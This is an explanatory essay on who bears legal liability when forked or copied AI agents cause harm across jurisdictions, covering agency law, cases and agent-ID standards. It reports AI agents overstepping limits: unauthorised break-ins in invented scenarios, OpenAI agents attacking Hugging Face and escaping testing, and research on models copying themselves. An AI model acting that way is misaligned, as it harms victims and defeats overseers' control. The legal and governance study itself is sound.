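# Who is responsible when copies of an AI agent run in several countries

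## How an AI agent is copied and moved, and who could answer for it

An AI agent is a computer program in which a trained model chooses and takes actions towards a goal, such as ordering stock or repairing software, without a person approving each one. Anyone who has an agent's files can copy it, and the copies can run at the same time for different people on servers in different countries. If a copy does damage, the victim will want to know who is responsible. The search usually starts with the individual who did the act, but with an agent there may be dozens of near-identical candidates, some of which no longer exist.

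Legal scholars have started to treat this as a separate problem. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a fictional household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection and brings in several other companies' AI programs to help. Three months later, two FBI agents visit the householder because one of these programs has used default passwords to get onto a defence contractor's network. The householder cannot find out which program approved the connection. It is also unclear whether the assistant and its copies count as one agent or eighteen.

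### The parts of an agent and what happens to them in copying

An agent is built around a model, which is a file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model responds to text. The agent also has instructions (a standing text from the company that built it, plus the current task), memory (the conversation so far and any notes from earlier work) and tools (connections that let it search the web, send an email or place an order). Many tools need keys, which are passwords or secret strings that give access to an account with a bank, a shop or a cloud company.

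Agents usually share weights. A hundred agents can send requests to the same weights on the same company's machines, and starting another then takes little more than a page of instructions and an empty memory. A copy is one running instance of an agent, with its own history from the moment it starts. According to Arbel and colleagues, a new copy can receive the weights alone, the weights with the instructions, or the entire conversation up to that point. How much copies share affects responsibility. Two copies with only the weights in common have the same abilities but may be doing unrelated jobs for people who don't know each other, whereas two copies of a whole conversation begin with the same task, memories and, unless somebody changes them, keys. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that the tokens programs use to log in to online services usually identify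 only a user or a device. A shop will therefore treat orders from two copies with the same token as coming from a single customer.

Forking an agent means starting two or more copies from the same saved state. The copies are identical at that moment, but their histories differ from then on. Users of ordinary chatbots do something similar without noticing when they ask for an answer to be regenerated. Under the definitions of Chan and colleagues, this creates a new "instance", which corresponds to one user and one history of interaction. Forked copies can soon behave differently. Models normally choose their words partly by chance, so even the same input can lead two copies to different actions. People also give them different orders, one copy may malfunction, and an attacker may hijack one copy but not the others.

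Moving an agent means saving its state on one server, loading that state on another and stopping the original. If the original keeps running, the result is a fork. In a merge, one copy takes in the memories or results of several, so it has more than one parent. The lineage is the record of which copy came from which, when and through whom. After a merge, it is no longer a simple family tree.

Deleting a copy stops it and erases its memory, which was the main thing that set it apart from other copies. The weights survive, and any other copies keep running. Unless somebody kept a record elsewhere, the evidence of what the deleted copy did is lost too. In the household story, some of the helper programs had shut down months before the investigators arrived, so nobody could question them or inspect what they had done.

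### Where a copy runs

It is harder to say where an agent is than where a person is. The model usually retains nothing of a conversation between requests. The program that runs the agent resends the history each time, so any machine that holds the weights can produce the next answer, even one far from the machine that produced the last. Customers of Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, can set where the model runs for each request, according to the company's *Data residency* documentation. The default, "global", allows the model to run in any available geography. A customer who wants the model to run only in the United States pays 1.1 times the standard rate on current models.

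Cloud companies that offer models to their own customers have similar settings. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* describes how Amazon's cloud business can send requests, including those from agents, to data centres worldwide, for about 10 per cent less than it charges to keep them within one geography. The log entries stay in the region where the customer made the request, so a company in Frankfurt would find its records there although the computing may have taken place on another continent. Google Cloud's global setting routes traffic to wherever in the world the company has capacity. Microsoft may process prompts in any of its regions under a global deployment, but stored data remains in the geography that the customer chose.

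A European setting limits where requests are processed, but not to one country. One AWS setting spreads requests for a Claude model across six regions, in Sweden, France, Italy, Spain, Ireland and Germany. Microsoft's European zone covered nine countries as of May 2026, including Norway and Switzerland, which are outside the European Union. Tools can add more locations. A customer can restrict Claude to machines in the United States, but Anthropic warns that a connected service such as Slack or Google Drive still processes data on its own infrastructure, which may be abroad.

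These documents establish where requests may go, though an entire conversation might still take place in one building. Anthropic includes a field in each reply that records where the model ran, and a careful customer could save it. But a customer who leaves the setting at "global" has not chosen a country, and customers have a financial reason to leave it there.

### Agents in large groups

Some products already run agents in groups. Arbel and colleagues cite the announcement of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. Such sub-agents share a model but typically receive different pieces of the work, so they are more loosely related than forks of one saved state. With so many sub-agents, working out which one did what is still a practical problem. Groups of agents can also do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the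 model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

The person responsible for an AI agent may also be unable to supervise all its copies. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) observe in *Law at the Speed of AI* that agents can create further agents faster, and in greater numbers, than that person could review. Their definition of an AI agent expressly includes a copy that another agent has made of itself. Asking the person to approve risky steps does not solve the problem, because every new copy can send its own requests for approval, so the requests increase with the number of copies. Arbel and colleagues expect even careful users to prefer, other things being equal, that nobody can trace an agent's acts back to them, and they estimate that starting a new copy is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a sham company.

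A person or a company started each chain of copies described so far, but that may change. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported for Anthropic in October that small models can already carry out many of the individual steps of copying themselves to other devices. The models cannot yet complete the whole process reliably, but may be able to within months. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes the software executive Gregory Kurtzer, who disputed the forecast because the researchers had explicitly told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without a login. His objection bears on how soon such copies might appear in the wild. Any that did appear would have a developer and perhaps a victim, but possibly nobody who deployed them. Blycha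 and colleagues, who want the law to require registration of agents, concede that their scheme could not prevent a freely downloadable model from spreading to hardware outside it. The scheme could only limit what such a copy obtains from businesses that deal solely with registered agents.

### The parties, and an invented case

An ordinary copy involves several parties. The developer trained the model or built the agent. The operator, which some laws call the deployer, deploys a copy and sets its task. The host is the company whose servers run the copy. The user gives the copy its day-to-day instructions and may be the operator's employee or customer. The victim suffers the loss and may never have dealt with any of the others.

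One company can fill more than one of these roles. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all develop systems and also run them for users. They also mention chains in which one company runs a system for a second, which modifies it and serves it to a third. Some people run a model for themselves, on their own or rented hardware, with no company in between that could monitor the copy or switch it off.

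An invented case lets readers compare answers on the same facts. A developer in the United States licenses an agent that buys goods for businesses. Three companies operate 100 copies of it, all started from one saved state.

| Operator | Where its copies run | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| German wholesaler | Frankfurt | 60 |
| Brazilian partner company | Virginia, United States | 30 |
| Contractor in Singapore | Singapore | 10 |

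One of the hundred copies breaks into the computer system of a supplier in Australia and causes a loss of 100,000 euros. A person or an automatic clean-up then deletes that copy. The supplier's log contains the name of the model and the time of the break-in, but nothing else that would help identify the intruder.

The name is poor evidence. All hundred copies share it, so it cannot distinguish the wholesaler's from the contractor's. It also doesn't prove that the intruder was one of the hundred because, as Chan and colleagues observe, any attacker can put an AI system's name into a request. (In the invented case the intruder was one of them, but the supplier cannot tell this from its log.) The time is more useful if the operators recorded what their copies were doing at that minute. As for place, the facts already involve Australia, Germany, Brazil, Singapore and the United States. If the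 wholesaler uses a European setting like the one AWS offers, the model behind a "Frankfurt" copy may have been running in Sweden or Italy during the break-in.

The supplier's complaint raises three easily confused questions: which copy caused the harm, who must pay for it, and who is to blame. Tracing the break-in to one of the ten copies in Singapore would narrow the inquiry but not settle who is to blame. The contractor might have given that copy a reckless task, an outsider might have hijacked it, or the developer might have built the agent badly. Sometimes blame can be assigned without identifying the copy. If the developer had knowingly shipped the agent with a flaw, all hundred copies would have had that flaw, and the developer would be at fault whichever of them acted.

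A person or company can have to pay without being at fault or being shown to have done the act. Employers often have to pay for their staff's wrongdoing even when they were not careless themselves. Courts have also occasionally ordered payment without finding out who did the act. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian paternity dispute in which a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was the father and neither twin would admit to it. The court ordered both to pay child support. Forked copies are like the twins in that the usual test cannot tell them apart. Unlike the twins, however, the deleted copy cannot be questioned and has no money of its own. Unless the law gives agents a way to hold property, anyone who pays the supplier will be a person or company that stood behind the copy.

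According to Blycha and colleagues, current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it the authority it used. They call this the "legal attribution gap". In the invented case, a perfect log would show the supplier which copy broke in, but the supplier would still have to argue about whether the contractor, the developer or somebody else owes it 100,000 euros.

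There are four competing views on who should answer to the supplier. The first is that whoever deploys an agent answers for every copy of it. This fits the legal scholar Jack Balkin's position, which Arbel and colleagues quote, that the law's task is to divide rights and duties among human beings. The second focuses on the single copy that acted. Every running copy would have its own identifier, much as Chan and colleagues propose, so that the supplier could tell that copy from the other ninety-nine. The third, proposed by Arbel and colleagues, is that a group of agents answers as one legal entity, an "algorithmic corporation" that humans own and AI agents run. The fourth is that several of the parties behind the hundred copies share the loss, since the copy that acted may never be identified.

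## The view that whoever deploys the agent answers for every copy

According to the first view, an agent is a tool, and the person or company that put it to work owes the victim compensation, whether it started one copy or sixty. The Australian supplier therefore has to find the company that was running the copy that broke in, but not the copy itself.

Two Yale law professors, Ayres and Balkin (2024), make the fullest case for this position in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Many legal rules depend on what a wrongdoer intended, and AI programs do not have intentions as people do. If courts insisted on intention, a company could escape liability by handing work to software. Ayres and Balkin would instead have courts judge the program's behaviour by an objective standard, usually reasonable care, and hold those who design, deploy, offer or use the technology responsible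 when it falls short. A developer can therefore still be liable when somebody else deployed its agent. In the ordinary case, though, the operator is the obvious defendant, because it chose the task, decided how many copies to start and keeps the profit.

### Why a person and not a copy

Liability can compensate victims only if the liable party has money, and it deters only if that party minds losing it. A human agent who exceeds instructions may lose the job, forfeit pay or be sued, and takes those risks into account. Desai and Riedl (2025) point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that software does not, and that even the negative scores developers use in training are not penalties in this sense. Threatening a copy that owns nothing and may exist for ten minutes is pointless, but the company that started it can respond by rewriting its instructions, revoking its keys or running fewer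 copies.

Another argument for holding the deployer responsible is that companies might otherwise blame their software. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. When he asked for the money, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives. The tribunal that hears small claims in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It reasoned that a company is responsible for what is on its website, whether the words come from a fixed page or a chatbot. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but Desai and Riedl consider the airline's argument predictable and think courts should not encourage it, because the more independence people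 ascribe to software, the more companies will use that independence to limit their own liability. Copying would make the excuse easier to use, since an operator could keep what most copies earned and blame one it had already deleted.

Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. If the German wholesaler had used sixty human buyers, it would have been liable for the wrongs they committed at work. It is hard to see why the supplier should be worse off because the wholesaler chose cheaper AI agents instead.

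Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, should be adjusted rather than replaced. He points out that courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice, where it may be unclear whether a treatment would have helped the patient. This is his reply to critics who say AI is too opaque for anyone to prove what caused a harm. Later that year, he argued in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that current agents resemble traditional products more than people commonly assume. His article covers only what he calls "weak" AI, which performs specific tasks without a person's general intelligence. That description fits a purchasing agent better than it fits the agents that spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face. The malpractice comparison is also weaker for copies, because a patient normally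 knows which hospital gave the treatment, while someone harmed by a copy may not know who deployed it.

This view can be applied without deciding what an AI agent is. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) separate legal status (whether something is a person in law) from attribution (which person the law holds to account for conduct). They conclude that attribution can achieve the practical results that other scholars seek from legal personhood for AI. Courts could then treat an agent's conduct as legally important and still hold a company liable for it.

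### Vicarious liability and scope of employment

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its staff's wrongs even if it was not careless itself. In common-law countries such as the United States and Australia, a claimant typically has to prove that the wrongdoer was an employee, that the employee committed a tort, and that the tort fell within the scope of the employment. All three elements are hard to apply when the worker is a program.

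The most obvious gap between agency law and AI agents is consent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of case law that US lawyers rely on, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees to do so. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that software does not agree to anything. A comment in the *Restatement*, which Kolt quotes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), also rules out treating a computer program as a principal or an agent. Kolt reports that scholars disagree about whether agency law should apply to AI anyway, and suggests that the case for applying it may grow stronger as agents become more autonomous.

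A court can get around this problem by analogy. As Ayres and Balkin put it, the court need only find that the operator stands where an employer would stand, not that the copy was an employee. The US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects courts to ask whether the company that deployed an agent had authorised what it did. Authority can be express, as when the wholesaler's settings allow copies to log in to suppliers' websites, or implied, as when the wholesaler has watched them do so for months without objecting. A company can also ratify an act, meaning approve it afterwards, by knowingly accepting its benefits, for instance by continuing to use a price list after learning that a copy stole it. Apparent authority, where an outsider reasonably relies on the impression a company has given, matters for orders and promises but hardly for a break-in, because the supplier did not rely on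 the intruder.

The requirement of a tort is less obvious and harder to meet. An employer is liable only if the employee committed a wrong, and only someone with a legal duty can commit one. O'Keefe (2025) explains in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that software currently has no legal duties, and he compares two solutions. Legislators could give AI agents real duties without giving them rights. Alternatively, courts could ask whether the act would have been a tort if a human had done it and, if so, hold the operator responsible. O'Keefe prefers real duties, partly because the comparison with a human fails when an agent does things no human can, such as delegating work to copies of itself. The comparison works well enough for a simple break-in, since a human buyer who broke into a supplier's computers would be committing a wrong in most legal systems.

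The remaining issue is scope of employment, which is wider than permission. A haulage firm that forbids speeding is still liable when its driver speeds on a delivery. Under the *Restatement*, an employee acts outside the scope of the job when pursuing an independent course of conduct that is not intended to serve the employer. A test about intentions does not suit a program without any, so Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. A court could then compare the act with the task. A copy that broke in to read the supplier's lowest prices was still doing its job, though badly. The operator would have a much better defence if an outsider had hijacked the copy to mine cryptocurrency, because the copy would no longer have been doing the operator's job.

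These rules come from the common law. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) criticises the literature for relying heavily on them and leaving out civil-law and other systems. The omission matters for a German defendant, because under section 831 of the German Civil Code an employer can escape this kind of liability by showing that it took proper care in choosing and supervising the worker.

### Careless selection and supervision

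A claimant can avoid all these difficulties by suing the operator for its own carelessness. The claimant must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss, but need not show that the copy was an employee, had duties or stayed within its job. Ayres and Balkin's examples of carelessness include using a program that nobody has properly trained or controlled, designing a dangerous one, and hosting a program for others to use when a reasonable person would foresee harm. They also say that the decision to use AI at all can be careless.

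The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz says a court might examine how the company chose its supplier, how it tested the agent, whether it monitored the results and kept people involved, and how it responded to incidents. The firm expects the standard to rise as the industry settles on good practice, so that leaving agents largely unsupervised may count as careless in a few years even if it seems normal now.

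Copying makes some of this easier to prove. If the wholesaler gave its agent a key to every supplier's system and set no limit on what the agent could do with it, all sixty copies share that mistake, just as all hundred would share a flaw introduced by the developer. The supplier can prove the mistake without knowing which copy acted. The number of copies can also be evidence, because a court can judge a company's decision to start sixty agents when it can supervise only five.

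But the supplier must still show that the carelessness caused the loss. However badly the wholesaler supervised its own copies, its carelessness did not cause the loss if the intruder belonged to the contractor in Singapore. A careful operator owes nothing under a rule based on carelessness, but would still have to pay under vicarious liability. The court's choice between the two rules therefore decides who bears the loss when an agent causes harm that reasonable precautions would not have prevented.

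### When nobody can name the employee

Large organisations faced a version of the copy problem long before AI. In the English case of *Cassidy v. Ministry of Health* (1951), a patient went into hospital for an operation on two stiff fingers and came out with a practically useless hand. Several members of staff had treated him, and he could not show which of them had been careless. The Court of Appeal held the hospital liable anyway, because it was responsible for all the staff who might have been at fault.

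This reasoning also applies to copies. The wholesaler answers for all sixty of its copies, so if the intruder was one of them, the supplier doesn't need to find out which. It also matters less that the copy was deleted, because the supplier needs evidence that leads to a company, not to a particular run of a program. An account name, a payment record or a network address could be enough. On this view, a login token that leads to the wholesaler is also enough, even if it identifies only a user and can't be used to tell copies apart.

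However, the rule applies only if everyone who might have caused the patient's injury works for the same employer. If an independent clinic could equally have caused it, *Cassidy* would not have settled whether the hospital or the clinic should pay.

### What one copy knows when another acts

Some claims depend on what the deployer knew. Suppose the supplier emailed one Frankfurt copy in March to say that automated buyers must stay out of its stock system, and a different Frankfurt copy entered it in June. The wholesaler will seem much more at fault if it knew about the warning, but perhaps no human there saw it.

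Employers are generally treated as knowing what their human employees learn on the job. US courts have sometimes gone further and added together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than 10,000 dollars in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the reports required by law. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a second knew another part, the bank knew both. The appeal court approved this instruction. Lawyers call this the collective knowledge doctrine. Later US courts have treated it warily, particularly where a claimant needs to prove dishonesty, because combining facts known separately by innocent employees does not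 establish an intent to deceive.

The doctrine has some appeal when one operator runs all the copies. The wholesaler could have given its copies a shared file of warnings far more easily than a bank can make its tellers talk to each other, and it should hardly benefit from a decision not to. But it is debatable whether text in a program's memory counts as knowledge and, if so, whether the company has that knowledge. A cautious court might count only warnings that the wholesaler's staff could have read.

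The doctrine applies only within a single company. A warning to a copy in Virginia would count, at most, against the Brazilian partner, because the wholesaler and the partner are separate businesses. Anything already in the saved state reached all hundred copies, but that alone does not show that the three operators knew of it. It may be stronger evidence about what whoever prepared the saved state knew.

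In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal judged what a company knew by the state of mind of the programmer who wrote its trading software. B2C2 used the software to trade cryptocurrency on an exchange that Quoine ran. The programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate, for times when the program could find no market prices. A fault on Quoine's side then caused trades at about that price. Quoine reversed them, B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 had known that the other side was trading by mistake. No human at B2C2 had been watching. The majority considered the programmer's knowledge from the writing of the program until the trades took place, and found that he had not known of any such mistake. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented.

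On that approach, asking what any of the hundred copies knew would be useless. But the majority relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the programmer had in effect made each decision in advance. Nobody does that for an AI agent. Courts could still ask what the operator knew when it deployed the agent, or what it ought to have known. The second question is close to the standard that Ayres and Balkin recommend.

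### Statutes, a model law and two groups of lawsuits

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars the kind of argument Air Canada made. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot defend themselves on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation and about other people's share of the fault. An operator in the invented case therefore could not plead that its copy had acted by itself, but it could plead that the intruder was somebody else's copy.

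In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*. It lets the parties to a contract agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated system's action is. If they have not, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. So if two of the wholesaler's copies each ordered the same pallet of paper, both orders would be the wholesaler's. However, the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user could not have expected it. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, and this one concerns contracts, so the supplier could not rely on it in a claim over a break-in.

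Two US lawsuits complicate the view that the deployer is responsible, because both were brought against the software's provider. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, which supplied the AI tools used to screen candidates, rather than the employers that had rejected him. In 2024 a federal court in California let discrimination claims go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, and in 2025 it allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of a much larger group of applicants. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither decided whether the tools discriminated. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Perplexity's shopping agent had logged in to Amazon accounts at the account holders' request. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, a federal court provisionally ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, because the users had given permission but Amazon had not.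 The case was on appeal when the firm wrote. Neither claimant needed to know which run of the software had done what.

The closest official case to the copy problem is California's suit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes coordinated actions by hundreds of individual agents, but it calls the whole episode "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and does not single out any agent in its opening pages. The state accuses the company itself of testing models it knew to be dangerous, with protections deliberately removed, in an environment with exploitable flaws, and of ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more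 than 80 times during testing.

The legal grounds are public nuisance, roughly the creation of a danger to the community, and California's Unfair Competition Law. Both concern OpenAI's own conduct, so the state avoids the question of whether software can commit a tort. The suit is at an early stage, and its claims are allegations. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (Barmann, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who responded that the state appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The case is easy in one respect, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents and there was no second operator to blame.

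### One operator, several operators or none

If one company ran all the copies, which copy acted has little effect on compensation. The operator will still want to know so that it can repair the fault, and it may need the details to claim on its insurance or recover money from the developer. The supplier will sometimes need them too, because a hijacked copy raises different questions about scope than an obedient one. But the operator is better placed to investigate, and a court could reasonably draw conclusions against an operator that had destroyed its own records.

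When several companies operate copies of the agent, liability depends on which company was running the copy that acted. In the invented case, this narrows the question from a hundred copies to three businesses, but the doctrines described so far do not settle which one. Vicarious liability makes each employer answer only for its own workers. If the supplier cannot identify the company, it needs a rule that lets a victim recover from several possible wrongdoers, such as joint and several liability.

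If a thief takes the agent's files from the wholesaler and runs them on rented servers, the thief is the operator. The wholesaler did not set the task and gains nothing from it. It may still be liable for leaving the files or the keys unprotected, if a reasonable company would have foreseen the theft, but that liability is for poor security rather than for running the agent. To avoid being held responsible as the operator, the wholesaler must show that the intruder was the stolen copy and not one of its own sixty. Hijacking is an intermediate case, because the wholesaler started the copy but an outsider took control of it. The wholesaler's liability may then depend on how easily an outsider could do so.

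A final objection is that there may be nobody who launched the copy. In an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years, legal persons that are not human, from Roman associations to Hindu idols, have acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. She argues that AI agents reverse this, because they act without any legal status and sometimes no identifiable human is in the responsible position.

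Defenders of this view can trace a copy back through the copies that started it to the person who deployed the first one. That person is connected to the later copies, much as OpenAI's alleged responsibility did not end when its agents left the test environment. The connection weakens with distance. It is easy to hold someone to account for starting an agent that copied itself once, under the same instructions. But if someone published a model, a stranger modified it, and months later it spread by itself, the publisher did not deploy the harmful copy in any ordinary sense. The claim against the publisher is then about careless design or release, and if the release was reasonable, the victim may have no one to sue.

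### Unknown, insolvent or powerless operators

Desai and Riedl explain that under agency law, a human agent who makes a contract without revealing whom it is for becomes a party to the contract, so the other side can at least claim from the agent. This gives human agents a reason to disclose whom they represent. If the operator of an AI agent stays hidden, the other side has nobody to claim from, and the copy faces no liability that would encourage disclosure.

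Desai and Riedl reply that anonymity online takes effort. Most useful services require an account, a key or a credit card, and an operator who wants to hide behind an agent must first disguise all of these. They also want developers to train agents to disclose whether they are acting for a user. The reply works for purchases, where the seller has to cooperate, but it is weaker for break-ins, where the intruder avoids needing that cooperation. Hiding will probably also become easier, since copies are so easy to start. A victim can sometimes sue unnamed defendants and ask a court to order hosts to reveal their customers, but that takes time and is harder when the operators are abroad.

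Long before AI, small companies caused losses they could not pay for, and legislators sometimes responded by making insurance compulsory, as with cars. Copying can make the problem larger, since a firm with two employees and almost no assets can run a thousand agents. The usual reply is that the victim may also be able to sue the developer or the host. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects vendors to write contracts that shift liability to deployers, and deployers to demand compensation from vendors. Such terms settle which business ultimately pays, but they don't prevent the victim, who is not a party to them, from suing any of the businesses.

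One version of the complaint that operators cannot control their agents is that nobody could have predicted what the copy would do, so it is unfair to make the operator pay. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) describes a founder who gives several agents their initial instructions and then leaves them to run a start-up without oversight. It may be hard, he notes, to hold the founder vicariously liable for what they do. Ayres and Balkin would answer that the founder chose to give up oversight, and that a stranger harmed by the agents has a better claim to protection than the founder does. That argument is persuasive when the victim, like the Australian supplier, had no say in the matter. But Herbosch warns that some uses of AI benefit people other than those who pay for them, so operators who bear all of the harm but receive only part of the benefit may abandon uses that are good for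 society.

The other version of the objection is that the operator is the wrong person to hold responsible because somebody else had more control. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission, says several parties shape an agent's behaviour. One trains the model, another hosts it with standing instructions, a developer adds prompts and tools, and the user types a request. The companies' instructions usually override the user's, and the paper concludes that the service provider should take full responsibility for what its agents do. This objection is the hardest to answer because those who raise it agree that people should pay and disagree only about which people. A shopper who asks an agent to buy shoes may technically have deployed it, but controls almost nothing about how it behaves. Holding the deployer responsible works best for businesses that configure their agents, supply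 the keys and decide how many copies to run, as the wholesaler does. For consumers, responsibility probably has to shift to the provider, against whom the claims in *Amazon v. Perplexity* were directed.

### The supplier's claim for 100,000 euros

Suppose the supplier finds a login record from the time of the break-in, and the account belongs to the contractor in Singapore. The supplier can now sue the contractor, although it still does not know which of the contractor's ten copies acted. If the court accepts the analogy with employment, the supplier must show that the break-in was closely enough connected to the buying task, and the contractor then pays even if it was careful. Otherwise, the supplier must prove that the contractor chose, configured or supervised its copies carelessly and that this led to the break-in. An overly broad key shared by all ten copies would be good evidence of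 carelessness.

The facts so far include no such record. The wholesaler ran sixty of the hundred copies, which is weak evidence against it, though it may tempt the supplier to sue. The copies had different tasks and may have dealt with different suppliers, so the intruder was not necessarily more likely to come from the largest group. Each operator can truthfully say that two others were running the same agent, and AB 316 would not prevent this defence even if Californian law applied.

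The supplier might still win if it can show that one company controlled all the copies. Businesses are not usually liable for the wrongs of independent contractors, but much depends on who was in control. If the wholesaler wrote the instructions, issued the keys and assigned the tasks for all hundred copies, and the Brazilian and Singaporean companies did little more than pay for servers, a court could treat the wholesaler as the real operator of every copy. The reasoning in *Cassidy* would then apply to all hundred, and the wholesaler would owe the 100,000 euros whichever copy broke in. If the three companies ran their copies independently, the supplier cannot recover from any of them as operator until it finds out whose copy broke in.

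## The view that every running copy needs its own identity

The Australian supplier's log does not show which copy broke in. Supporters of copy-level identifiers would give every running copy its own identifier before any harm occurs. The identifier would be linked to the company behind the copy, and the copy would present it when dealing with anyone else. This is compatible with the idea that the deployer should pay, since the victim could use the identifier to find the deployer. People could also treat one copy differently from the rest, for instance by shutting it down without stopping the other fifty-nine in Frankfurt.

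### What an identifier contains and who issues it

The best-known proposal is *IDs for AI Systems*, in which Chan and colleagues compare identifiers for AI with serial numbers on consumer products. Serial numbers help manufacturers recall faulty items and help courts work out who is liable for them. An aircraft's tail number lets people look up the maintenance history of that plane, as well as information about every plane of its type. People dealing with an agent also need both kinds of information, such as whether anyone has complained about that particular copy and how easily an attacker can manipulate the model that all the copies share.

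An ID in this proposal consists of an identifier, which is a string unique to one instance, and attributes, which are facts attached to that string. The simplest identifier has one part for the system and another for the instance. The hundred copies in the invented case would each have a different second part but share the first, except for any copies an operator had retrained. For attributes, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest the developer's published description of the system, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. They would add the user's identity only where the stakes are high, such as when an agent controls critical infrastructure.

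The company that runs the system for its users would issue the identifiers, because it can generate a new one whenever somebody opens a session. In the invented case, that could be the wholesaler or the developer, depending on whose software starts the copies. But the issuer will not notice every new instance. A user could combine answers from two instances in a third program at home, and people who run a model on their own hardware have no issuer.

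An identifier is useful as evidence only if it is hard to fake. Someone could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one in the issuer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption prevents the alteration, and a digital signature exposes the forgery. Misuse of a genuine ID is harder to prevent, particularly if copying an agent also copies its secret keys. Chan and colleagues therefore warn against treating an ID as the sole or conclusive evidence in an investigation, since an innocent user may lack the money or expertise to show that the system was wrong. They recommend limited experiments, starting with large financial transactions and services that contact people. They would still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with a cap on their requests.

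### Standards work since 2024

A standard is hard to write partly because "agent identity" can refer to several things. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the trained model, the agent as configured, the running process, and the permission to act for a person or company. Only the running process corresponds to a copy. Large companies already have tools for identifying processes on their own servers. Under one standard, SPIFFE, each process gets a short-lived certificate after a check of details such as which software image it came from. The US payments company Block uses SPIFFE for agents in production. The certificate shows that a trusted process is running, but a hijacked agent would still have a valid one.

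The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a standard behind many "log in with" buttons, is mainly concerned with permission. Its white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that when agents pass work to other agents, the service that receives the final request must be able to verify every step back to the original user, not just the last agent. The foundation also wants agents to act openly on a user's behalf instead of posing as the user. The token would then have separate fields for the person and the agent, as Otsuka and colleagues explain. Tobin South, who co-chairs the foundation's group on AI identity, says in iTNews Asia's *When AI agents act, who is legally responsible?* that most agents still impersonate their users, so no clear record shows whether the person or the program acted.

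The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. It names five areas for work, including how to authenticate agents and prevent anyone from plausibly denying an action later. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April and found no guidance on implementation. China may be closer to a rule about copies. Its internet regulator has called for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer and certificates. A national standards committee is also drafting identifiers for an agent's software package and its individual instances.

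Other proposals are internet drafts, which are working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) proposes that every request carry an Agent-ID and an Owner-ID. The Owner-ID must lead to a document that gives the legal identity of a person or organisation, and an agent transferred to a new owner must get a new Agent-ID. The draft has no formal standing, and this version was due to expire on 3 December 2026.

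Hood's method can also easily fail to distinguish one copy from another. The Agent-ID is a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the agent's founding document, and the same document always produces the same hash. If all hundred copies started with one founding document, they would share an Agent-ID. Separate identifiers for sessions and tasks could help tell them apart, but each copy would need its own document to get a different Agent-ID.

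### How a fork gets permission to buy something

A credential is a signed statement of whom an agent acts for and what it may do. The signer uses a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In a delegation chain, each credential authorises its holder to issue another one with narrower permissions.

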